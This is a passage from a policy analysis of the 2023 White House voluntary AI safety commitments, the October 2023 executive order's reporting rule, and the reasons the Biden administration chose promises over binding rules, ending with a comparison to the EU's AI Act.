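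Using outside evaluators therefore made governments less dependent on developers for expertise. People outside the companies chose many of the tasks and read the answers, which was a real improvement over relying on a developer's own tests. Governments still depended on developers indirectly for access, because developers decided whether the evaluators could see a model before its release, and in what form.

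Britain gained more than the United States because it used its partners while building a team. Hogarth reported at the end of October that the taskforce's researchers had 150 years of combined frontier AI experience, three times the September figure. Soon afterwards, the taskforce's successor, AISI, reported in its *Third progress report* that it had begun testing models before release. It kept buying outside help, including through a £2.3 million contract from October 2024 to run a fund for external evaluations (Contracts Finder, 2025).

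The British contracts are also evidence against the strong form of the capacity explanation, which holds that governments had no useful alternative to promises. The British department had one frontier AI researcher in June, but by late July it was paying a New York firm for specialist cyber work. The US government could presumably have hired the same firm. The few such evaluators could not have examined every important model for every government, but a shortage of civil servants who could test models did not by itself prevent a government from ordering a few outside tests.

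## What the White House commitments of July 2023 asked of companies

On July 21, 2023, the White House published *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short document containing eight promises, including external testing. Seven companies signed up that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tim Fist, writing with Scharre and colleagues, thought these were most of the companies with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model. On September 12 the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to a White House fact sheet.

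The July announcement also came with a fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet is worded more broadly than the full text of the commitments. In it, companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release". The testing pledge in the full text covers only some systems and doesn't contain the words "before release", although the reporting pledge refers to tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, is the better guide to what the companies agreed to.

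### The eight pledges

The companies' first promise was to red-team their models, both internally and with independent experts. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The list of subjects is fairly precise, but the pledge sets no minimum amount of testing. A company could hire two biologists for a week or fifty for six months and keep the promise either way. The pledge also leaves open which version of a model the experts test, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out. This had already mattered for GPT-4, because ARC never had the final version. To judge whether the testing was good enough, a government would need the test plans and results, people who understood both the models and the weapons, and preferably its own access to the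 models. The commitments acknowledge part of the difficulty, calling model evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry".

The pledge on information sharing is much weaker. Companies would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities, safety risks and attempts to get around safeguards. The only firm commitment is to establish or join a forum that develops shared standards. The forum "can" pass on warnings about new risks, but no company promised that it would. Five days after the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A government can easily check who belongs to a forum, and it knows what companies have told it,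 but it doesn't know whether a company has withheld something worse.

To protect unreleased model weights, companies would restrict access to staff whose jobs required it, keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" and set up a programme to detect insider threats. These are recognisable security measures, but each company sets its own standard. The insider programme has to match the company's protection of its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards those badly could guard its weights badly too. Checking how well a company protects its weights would take security specialists with permission to inspect its systems and access logs. Fist warned that doing something on paper in security was very different from doing it well enough to reduce the main risks.

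The security pledge does not stop a company from publishing its model weights. The only guidance on this is in the fact sheet, under which companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Scharre called the lack of a restriction a "gaping hole", because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

Companies also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme. This is probably the easiest pledge to check, because a reward scheme has to be public to attract reports. But the pledge set no minimum reward, and companies did not promise to fix what people reported. Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. As Michael Depp, another of Scharre's colleagues, observed, each user has to patch their own copy, and careless publicity could alert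 attackers before users have done so.

The pledge on AI-generated content is the most detailed. Companies agreed to develop watermarks (hidden marks) or provenance data (attached records) that identify the service behind an image, video or audio clip. They also agreed to build tools that let people check whether content came from their systems. An outsider with an account can test such a tool on sample content, but testing how easily the mark can be removed takes more skill. The pledge covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for that work, so a company could take five years without breaking it.

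This pledge does not cover text. Caleb Withers and Scharre called that a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text. Ee and O'Brien noted that watermarking text faced technical barriers, but could not tell whether these or political obstacles explained the omission.

For each significant new model in scope, companies promised a public report on its safety evaluations, its limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can check whether a report exists and covers these subjects, but a government would have to repeat some of the tests to check whether the results are right. The commitments sensibly let companies leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, but nothing obliged companies to give those findings to officials instead.

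The promise to prioritise research on societal risks is the vaguest commitment. Companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Almost any large technology company could claim to do all this already. Hiring more experts would not help a government check the promise, because there is no standard to check against. Wang and colleagues asked what would count as satisfactory protection of children, and noted that moderating what a model generates is very different from monitoring how young children use it.

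In the heading of the last pledge, companies promise to "develop and deploy" AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, but the paragraph underneath commits them only to "support" research on problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They would also support training for students and workers and help citizens understand the technology. A company might be able to meet the pledge with a single grant and a free online course.

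Wang and colleagues wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions based on the pledges. The number of questions per topic ranged from two on bug bounties to seven on public reports. Two researchers answered them separately for all 16 companies, and their initial answers differed in about a quarter of the 480 cases. The team attributed the disagreements to ambiguous wording and uneven company documents.

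| Pledge | Only for models in scope? | What a government would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes | Test plans and results, AI and weapons specialists, model access |
| Information sharing | No | Forum membership, companies' internal findings |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Security specialists, access logs, on-site inspection |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | The published terms of the scheme |
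| Marking AI-generated content | Yes | Sample content, the company's detection tool |
| Public reports | Yes | The report, and model access to repeat some tests |
| Research on societal risks | No | A definition of "enough", then budgets and staffing |
| Help with major challenges | No | A definition of "enough", then a list of projects |

### Which models counted

Where the White House commitments of July 2023 mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover any model already on the market.

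Meta's promises of red-teaming and a public report did not apply to Llama 2, whose weights it had published that same month, because the model was no more powerful than GPT-4. They would not have applied to a new open-weight model that merely equalled GPT-4 either. Fist noted that the clause also seemed to leave out narrower systems, however dangerous. Withers mentioned a drug discovery tool that researchers had redirected to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. A tool like that is not "overall" more powerful than GPT-4. Fist defended the clause on practical grounds, saying that so many people can build narrow systems that it would be nearly impossible to get promises from all of them.

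"Overall more powerful" has no definition, such as a benchmark score or an amount of training compute, so each company decides for itself whether a model qualifies. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the time of each new release. Suppose one company releases a model far stronger than GPT-4, and a second company then releases one that falls between the two. The second company's model is in scope if the frontier is fixed at July 2023, but not if the frontier moves with each release, in which case only models stronger than all earlier ones count. The named examples favour the fixed date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) took the clause to mean the next generation of models.

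A company's own view of whether a model is frontier can determine whether the public gets a safety report. OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models in April 2025 without one, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). The quoted remark did not mention the White House pledges, but the pledges' scope clause leaves this kind of judgement to companies.

### The September version

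The eight companies that joined in September agreed to a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It kept the headings of the pledges but changed their scope to models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself had produced. The change made sense for the newcomers because Adobe or Salesforce, for example, might never build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and the July clause would then have exempted all their models.

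For a leading company, the September clause could be narrower than the July one. If OpenAI had already released a successor to GPT-4 and then released a cheaper model, more powerful than GPT-4 but less powerful than the successor, the July clause would cover the cheaper model because its frontier is fixed at 2023. The September clause would not. It is unclear whether the first seven companies adopted the September wording, since the White House presented it as a second round of promises from new companies.

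The other changes are qualifications. Companies now had to pay attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so the maker of an image generator did not have to test whether the model could copy itself. But with a general-purpose model, a company may have to test for a dangerous capability to know whether the risk is relevant. The new text also made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". Companies write many of their own contracts, so they could use a confidentiality agreement with a customer as a reason to withhold a finding.

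The September text also recognises that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI, but it does not specify those responsibilities. Wang and colleagues objected that all 16 signatories had essentially the same list, including a pledge to secure model weights, which made little sense for companies that mostly did not develop models.

### How long the pledges last

In both versions, companies "intend" the pledges to stay in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The pledges have no end date and no procedure for withdrawing. It is also unclear whose regulations count, or how many of the eight subjects they must cover. If Congress passed a law that required only public reports, a company could argue that its reporting pledge had lapsed, that all eight had, or that none had. A law could also replace the pledges even if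 it were weaker than they are, so signatories have some reason to welcome a weak law.

Wang and colleagues note that the pledges remained in place after a new president withdrew Biden's later executive order on AI. Anthropic deleted them from its website in early 2025, but its cofounder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

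No federal rules had replaced the commitments by September 2026, when the United States was still relying on self-regulation by the major developers, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. At the state level, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the company's framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other rules. The framework covers dangerous capabilities, the protection of model weights and safety incidents, which overlap with the 2023 pledges. It is unclear whether one state's law is enough to end a promise made to the White House.

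### What the text left out

Under the commitments, companies choose the "independent domain experts" who test their models. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) noted that the pledges did not identify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (Michigan Public, 2023) gave the DEF CON contest as one example of third-party testing but otherwise found no clear outline of who the testers would be.

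The commitments set no deadlines and did not require companies to tell the government what they had done to comply. They specified no consequence for a bad test result. Companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them, and could release a model without any outside body's approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023).

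For a government that wanted to test models itself, the commitments' largest gap was access, the scarcest part of its technical capacity. Companies pledged to "engage closely" with governments on standards and information sharing, but did not promise any federal agency the use of a model before its release. Sunak had announced such early access for Britain in June.

A shortage of experts explains some of these gaps better than others. Specifying how much red-teaming is enough takes expertise, and perhaps nobody could have done it well in July 2023. But officials don't need to understand machine learning to set a deadline, ask for a yearly progress letter, or notice that a letter hasn't arrived.

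The commitments include no penalties, but a company that broke them might still have faced legal trouble. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had previously treated some companies' broken public promises as violations. Vague wording would make such a case harder to win. For example, the FTC could show fairly easily that a company had no bounty scheme, but would struggle to show that it had failed to "empower" its safety staff. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments and that it also needed legislation.

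### First reactions

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and Anna Makanju, a vice president of OpenAI, described them as "specific and concrete practices". In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) gave the companies some credit for stating their intentions in reasonable detail, but found the statements "vague or incomplete when it comes to accountability, enforcement, and timelines". They wanted target dates, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure. Makanju's description fits the pledges on bounties and on marking content quite well, but the complaint about timelines applies to all eight commitments.

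Morar and Trivedi also objected that advocates and academics had almost no role. Companies would consult civil society only "as appropriate", and only on information sharing and standards. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that corporate leaders should be part of the conversation but not lead it.

The policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke gave the most enthusiastic early defence of the commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023). Nonnecke argued that testing and reporting would produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence, and that companies could promise disclosures that a law might be unable to compel. A court had ruled that a Maryland law compelled speech by forcing online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, and had struck it down. A law forcing AI companies to open up their data and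 models could meet the same objection. This is a serious argument for relying on promises instead of compulsory disclosure, but it does not justify leaving deadlines out of those promises.

Nonnecke also overstated what the companies had agreed to. She wrote that they had committed to tools that would give auditors and researchers access to data and models, but the only such tools in the commitments are for checking whether a company's system produced a piece of content.

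Critics with differing politics doubted that the commitments would be enforced. Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the pledge was "toothless" and that little would change. James Steyer, who founded the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said that many technology companies had failed to keep voluntary pledges in the past. Bloomberg Government reported that the package partly formalised what the leading companies were already doing, which lends Denton's prediction some support. Microsoft was willing to go further than the commitments, and its president, Brad Smith, backed licences for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk systems.

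Scharre welcomed the commitments but wanted them to lead to binding rules. The White House also called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations in its preamble. One of the academics quoted in Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge* thought it critical to build capacity outside the industry to audit AI companies. Zients told Axios, in *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), that the president would press Congress for more authority and resources to monitor and regulate them.

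## Why the Biden administration chose voluntary commitments

The White House announced the first voluntary commitments in July 2023, 78 days after its May meeting with chief executives. In October, 101 days after that announcement, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on some of the same subjects. The government had gained hardly any AI experts in between, so a shortage of experts probably hadn't forced officials to rely on voluntary commitments in July.

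### From the May meeting to the October order

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had asked him to develop the administration's AI strategy, according to the profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. That spring, Reed had begun to think the public was not worried enough about AI, and he invited the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris and two colleagues to the White House.

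Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, described the next steps a year later on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast. He recalled that Biden and Harris brought in the chief executives to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. Officials then worked on the commitments with the companies, which came back with them in July. If Buchanan remembered correctly, the administration had chosen voluntary commitments by early May. In July, officials would then have been publicly defending a decision they had made more than two months earlier, so their statements would be weaker evidence of their reasons than a record of the discussion itself.

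The administration was working on other measures at the same time. On July 21 the White House said it was already developing an executive order. By September it had consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments, according to the White House fact sheet on the second round. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, hosted that round with Zients, and her department later became responsible for collecting companies' reports.

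### Reasons given at the time

Two days before the announcement, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, said on an Aspen Security Forum panel that there were no tools or methods for knowing whether an AI model was safe and effective. When the moderator asked whether models were therefore unsafe by definition, she replied that this wasn't known, and that it was "a bad place to be". Her remarks are recorded in an automated transcript of the panel, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*.

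She was more confident about misuse. Fraud with a cloned voice, for example, was already illegal, and agencies could pursue it under existing law, though they would struggle to keep up. But she said it was "not yet clear" what to do about the core technology. When the moderator asked whether her team would like to be invited to inspect the inner workings of a company's model, she avoided a direct answer and said what mattered was whether a policy reduced the risks.

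Prabhakar's admission supports the capacity explanation less than it first seems to, because she was describing the whole field's lack of testing methods, not a shortage of officials who could use them. Jack Clark of Anthropic described the same lack that month.

Zients came much closer to saying that the administration chose voluntary commitments because it lacked experts. On the day of the announcement, he told Axios (2023) that the administration would need legislation to "build the capacity to have the experts that we need", then to gain authority over the companies and make the new measures last. This is the clearest statement by a senior official that the government was short of experts. However, Zients was explaining why Congress should act next rather than why the administration had chosen voluntary commitments. His reason for the hurry was the government's slow response to social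 media, and he said "we've got to move fast".

In his remarks that day, published by the White House, Biden also mentioned social media and said that managing AI's risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight. He promised more executive action within weeks but did not mention a shortage of experts. By contrast, VOA's *US Works With Artificial Intelligence Companies to Mitigate Risks* reports that when Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, was asked what the commitments meant, he began by saying that the guiding aim should be "preserving our innovative edge".

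### Reasons given later

By June 2024, Buchanan was talking mainly about legal authority. He told the Washington AI Network that the government could not compel companies to tell the public where their training data came from, to mark AI-generated content or to make their systems more secure. He said that what it could compel was "ultimately a congressional question". He also pointed out that private companies had invented modern AI, whereas the government had been much more involved in the early nuclear and space programmes, so the administration had to work out what its relationship with the companies should be.

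Buchanan thought the government was solving its staffing problem. He said that a year earlier he would have expected it to struggle to recruit because the companies paid so well, but it had since hired hundreds of technical people and was turning good candidates away. His recollection is decent evidence that officials in 2023 expected trouble getting experts, and it suggests that they were too pessimistic.

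Buchanan gave another reason in March 2025, after leaving office. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an interview for the New York Times, Ezra Klein complained that officials had described an enormously important technology, yet "everything is voluntary". Buchanan called for "intellectual humility", saying that a government should understand what it is doing, and why, before it acts.

Zients's wish to move fast is compatible with Buchanan's wish to understand first if officials wanted light measures quickly and heavy ones later. But Buchanan was speaking after two years of investors accusing the administration of trying to control the industry, so he had an obvious reason to present its policy as modest.

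The first prediction of the capacity explanation, that officials should cite their own inability, is fairly well supported. Prabhakar admitted ignorance, and Zients admitted that the government needed experts it didn't have. But neither gave this lack of expertise as the reason for asking for voluntary commitments.

### How the reporting rule worked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. He based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful general-purpose models that could also be dangerous (Federal Register, 2023).

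Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were guarded, the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to make the model safer. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training operations are usually estimated as 6 × weights × tokens, so a model with a trillion weights would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. The order could therefore cover narrow biological models, which the scope clause of the July commitments left out.

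The order's threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Nvidia's A100 chip can do about 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the cluster would need about 320,000 of them, roughly 15 times as many as Meta had in 2022. Like the July commitments, the order applied mainly to systems that companies had not yet built.

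Before it starts training, a company can use numbers it already has to calculate whether it will cross these thresholds. An official can check the calculation without testing a model, but still has to trust the company's numbers.

The rule had large gaps. It gave officials information but no access to the models. It did not require companies to get approval before release, and its reporting section specified no penalty of its own. At first, it did not require safety testing either. NIST, the standards laboratory in Raimondo's department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of "any" such testing they had conducted on subjects such as biological weapons, so a company that had done none had no results to report. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the order made sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests", which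 was too strong a claim for this initial period. Once the guidance existed, companies would have to report how their models performed in tests based on it, which would in effect require them to run some.

Officials also had no ready way to check the results. Biden gave the Energy Department the same 270 days to plan tools to evaluate whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The department had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and its budget allowed.

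The table compares what companies promised in July with what the government could demand under the reporting rule.

| Subject | Companies' promise in July | Compulsory under the October rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Run tests and report on them publicly | Give the government the results |
| Protection of model weights | Restrict access and guard against insiders | Describe the protections |
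| AI-generated images, video and audio | Develop watermarks or provenance data | Nothing |
| Public safety reports | Publish one for each significant new model | Nothing |
| Training plans | None | Report them |
| Large computing clusters | None | Report their location and power |

### What October shows about July

Between July and October, the government went from requesting test results to demanding them, though its technical capacity stayed roughly the same. NIST's AI staff was still small the following year. The executive order was also evidence of the shortage, since in it Biden asked for reports based on guidance that nobody had written and commissioned tools that the Energy Department had yet to develop.

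Officials could introduce a binding reporting requirement with the staff they had. This contradicts the strong form of the capacity explanation, which holds that governments had no useful alternative to promises. The second prediction, that measures needing little expertise should have been possible, held in October. But in July the administration had asked only for promises about the same tests, so something other than capacity must have delayed the binding rule by three months.

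A defender of the capacity explanation could reply that the October rule depended on the July promises. Buchanan's account in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* partly supports this: the companies first promised to do safety tests, and the government then told them to share the results. Officials who could not test models themselves were relying on the companies to do it. This is consistent with the weak form of the explanation, that limited capacity made voluntary commitments more attractive. But companies were already doing some testing before July, as OpenAI had with GPT-4, and they certainly had training plans, so an order in July could have demanded both the test results and the plans.

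The reporting rule ended when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The government had little technical capacity when Biden signed the order. It had more technical staff by the time Trump rescinded it, though it had not hired all of them to test models. The binding rule ended because a new president wanted something different. Zients had said in July 2023 that only legislation would "hardwire" the administration's measures.

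### No statute and a divided Congress

It is hard to tell from the July commitments whether the main obstacle to binding rules was a lack of legal authority or a lack of experts, but the two explanations lead to different expectations for October. If the main obstacle was a lack of experts, we would expect the administration to have made compulsory whatever needed few experts to enforce. If it was a lack of legal authority, we would expect the administration to have compelled what existing law allowed and left everything else voluntary.

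Publishing safety reports and developing watermarks both remained voluntary, even though a duty to publish and a deadline for watermarks would have been easy to enforce. Buchanan said the government had no power to require watermarks or to make companies release information about their systems to the public. It did have a law that let it demand reports for itself, and it used that law. This pattern fits a shortage of legal authority better than a shortage of experts.

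This account depends on the administration's own reading of its powers, which other lawyers might have read more broadly or more narrowly. The usual "no statute" explanation also needs correcting, because the Defense Production Act was decades old by July 2023 and was available for reporting, although no statute covered most of what the companies promised.

Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, which made a new statute unlikely. Two outside observers inferred that this limited the White House's options. Emily Bender, a linguist, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that the White House might have felt "stymied by the split Congress", and Nonnecke thought that, given party politics, voluntary commitments were perhaps the strongest step available.

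Prabhakar was more hopeful at the time. She told the Aspen audience that over half the Senate had attended a classified briefing on AI, and that she couldn't tell from the senators' questions which party they belonged to. Biden met four leading senators the day after he signed the order. By June 2024, however, Buchanan conceded that little legislation had passed, and noted that Congress had been busy with Ukraine, government funding and the choice of a Speaker. So there is good evidence that Congress's inaction kept the promises voluntary, but less evidence that officials asked for them in May because they had already given up on Congress.

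### Speed and the bridge to law

Voluntary commitments seem to have been much quicker to obtain than the alternatives, and officials seem to have valued that speed when they chose them. Zients was explicit about speed in July 2023, and Buchanan later recalled him and Biden saying very early on that the government could not move at its usual pace. The think tank ITIF made the same case on the day of the announcement, arguing in *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023) that companies and governments could create and refine such commitments much faster than laws.

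Voluntary commitments were about six months faster than the executive order. The companies made their promises on July 21, 2023, while Commerce had until January 28, 2024 to begin requiring reports under the order. The time saved compared with a statute was far greater, since Congress had not passed one. A year later, several people quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* defended the promises as a fast and flexible first step that let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies.

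The Biden administration started with voluntary commitments because they were faster, but the White House said from the start that it would go further. O'Brien and Miller reported in July that the commitments were meant to address risks immediately while the administration made a longer push for legislation. In September the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

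The executive order is better evidence that the administration saw the voluntary commitments as a first step than its use of that phrase, which any government could apply to a weak measure. The administration was already working on the order when it announced the commitments, and issued it within about three months. The order's list of risks to test for also closely resembles the one in the red-teaming commitment, though the order leaves out chemical and radiological weapons, bias and other societal risks.

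The companies apparently did not expect this part of the order. Buchanan says in the 2025 interview that the labs "never knew that was coming" and that not all of them were pleased. He presumably meant the duty to share test results, because the White House had already announced that an order was coming.

There is good evidence that the administration meant the voluntary commitments to serve until binding rules were in place, at least for test results in the three months between July and October. This explanation is weaker for watermarks, public reports and the security of model weights, where binding rules depended on Congress, which did not act.

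### Competition with China

Records of officials rejecting a binding rule because it would help China would be strong evidence for this explanation. The public statements are weaker evidence, and while some support the explanation, others count against it. Fick's remark about America's innovative edge supports it, and Prabhakar told the Aspen audience that American leadership in the world depended on leadership in AI.

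But Prabhakar rejected the idea that regulation would hold the country back. In Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023), she compared regulation to the brakes on a car. Good regulation "actually lets you go faster", she said, because the driver is in control. She said this less than two weeks before the White House announced the commitments.

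Rivalry with China had also led the administration to impose binding rules. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes most of them, did not want the controls, but Buchanan argued that national security justified them. The comparison is imperfect, since export controls are meant to slow a rival, while licensing AI models would slow American developers. Still, the administration was not opposed in principle to regulating the industry, since it was willing to accept lost sales for one of the country's most valuable companies.

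Competition probably made officials more cautious about heavy rules. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that they did not want to limit AI's potential "unduly". But there is no good evidence that competition led officials to choose voluntary commitments over mandatory reporting, and requiring companies to send the government some test results would hardly have slowed them down.

### The companies' influence

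Companies could have influenced the wording of the promises or the decision to ask for promises at all. They almost certainly influenced the wording, because they could refuse to sign. Buchanan described officials working with the companies on the text, which is consistent with this, and Bender thought the vague language might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. Nonnecke told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded".

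Showing that the companies influenced the decision itself is much harder. That would take evidence that they had talked officials out of a binding rule, or that officials had dropped one to please them. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR in the report carried by Michigan Public that big companies like such agreements because established firms can shape the rules to their own benefit. That would give the companies a motive, but it is not evidence that they influenced the decision.

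Some evidence points the other way. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft publicly supported licensing, though it is easy to support a law that seems unlikely to pass. Some of the companies disliked the reporting rule, which according to Buchanan applied only to the top few. He cited this when he denied that the companies had captured the government. He was defending his own record, but the rule's high threshold supports his point that it fell on the largest developers and spared their smaller competitors.

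Other critics accused the administration of bullying the industry. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, called the agreement "anything but voluntary". They thought it fair to assume that the White House had made concessions to some companies and might have threatened others, but offered no example of either. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later claimed that officials had told him in May 2024 that they would allow only two or three large AI companies and control them directly. Buchanan, who had met Andreessen once, responded by pointing to the order's long section on competition. The accusations of bullying are no better documented than the claim that companies ran the process, and the two cannot both be the main explanation for the eight promises.

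### Rules that require a plan

Limited technical capacity did affect what the government asked for. In July and again in October, officials relied on companies to choose and run the tests. Research on regulation explains well why a government might do this, and why doing so does not require a voluntary approach.

A regulator can tell a factory to install a particular filter if it knows which one works, or limit what comes out of the chimney if it can measure the smoke. Without either ability, it can order the factory to study its own risks, write a plan to reduce them and follow the plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described this third approach in 2003 as management-based regulation.

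Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the idea to AI. They argue that regulators often know less than developers, and that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for a single set of design rules. Testing results is also difficult. Regulators can reasonably use the same test for a car's brakes whether or not they use AI, because brakes have a clear purpose, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that no comparable test exists. Coglianese and Crum would therefore require companies to manage their own risks, with continuous human oversight. Coglianese had made a similar case in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review a few months after Biden's order.

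The July promises look a lot like management-based regulation, except that they were voluntary. Companies were to choose their own tests and set their own security standards. A shortage of experts is a good reason to let companies write their own plans, but it doesn't justify making the plans optional, since Congress could have required the same things by law.

The strongest argument that limited technical capacity helps to explain the choice of voluntary commitments is that a legal duty nobody can enforce may be worth little more than a promise. If Congress had required every frontier developer to write a testing plan and send it to NIST, a company could have sent 30 pages of generalities. NIST's small AI staff might have been unable to show that the plan was inadequate, particularly without an agreed standard for such plans. Officials who foresaw this might reasonably have decided that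 a law was not worth a long fight in Congress.

There is some evidence that compulsory planning works better than the reply suggests. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, without specifying the methods or the results. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared changes at just over 31,000 plants and found that the rules measurably improved environmental performance. But factories also reported their chemical releases to a national inventory, so outsiders could use the data to judge whether the plans were working. There was no such inventory for the dangerous abilities of AI models.

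Even a duty that is hard to enforce has some advantages over a promise. It applies to companies that would have refused to sign, it can include a deadline, and a company cannot withdraw from it. Knowingly giving false information to a federal agency can be a crime, and officials hired later can start enforcing a duty that is already law. Promises can also be enforceable to some extent. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission had warned it would watch AI companies' public statements closely. But Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubted that a court would let the commission enforce an agreement it was not a party to, on a subject it had no specific authority to regulate.

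The reply also fits poorly with what the officials did. Zients and Biden asked for binding law while the government was still short of experts, and in October Biden imposed a reporting requirement before NIST had written the guidance or the Energy Department had built the tools for checking what companies submitted. They evidently thought a binding rule was worth having before they had the people to enforce it well.

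## Responses in the EU, China and Canada

The European Union, China and Canada faced the same new kind of AI model in 2023, and only Canada relied mainly on voluntary commitments. China had binding rules in force by August. The EU agreed on a binding law in December, although it had not yet hired the officials who would enforce it. The EU's decision counts against the capacity explanation, whose third prediction was that other governments with little technical capacity would also choose voluntary commitments.

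### The EU's AI Act

The EU was already writing a law on AI when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. Software that screens job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, so it was hard to classify under the draft.

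In the meantime, regulators could use privacy law, as Italy had against ChatGPT. *Algorithm Investigators* reported that the EU's data protection board launched a task force in April 2023 to coordinate several countries' investigations of OpenAI. But privacy law gave regulators no obvious way to make a company test whether its model could help with a cyberattack.

The European Parliament tried to fill this gap on June 14, 2023, by adopting amendments to the draft. Under the amendments, developers of "foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before release. They would also have to document the risks they could not remove, register each model in an EU database and keep its technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. The rules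 also covered models released under open-source licences.

The European Parliament left testing to developers and suggested that they involve independent experts. Five weeks later, the companies that signed the White House commitments promised much the same thing. Parliament evidently wanted to make testing a legal duty even though it expected companies to examine their own models.

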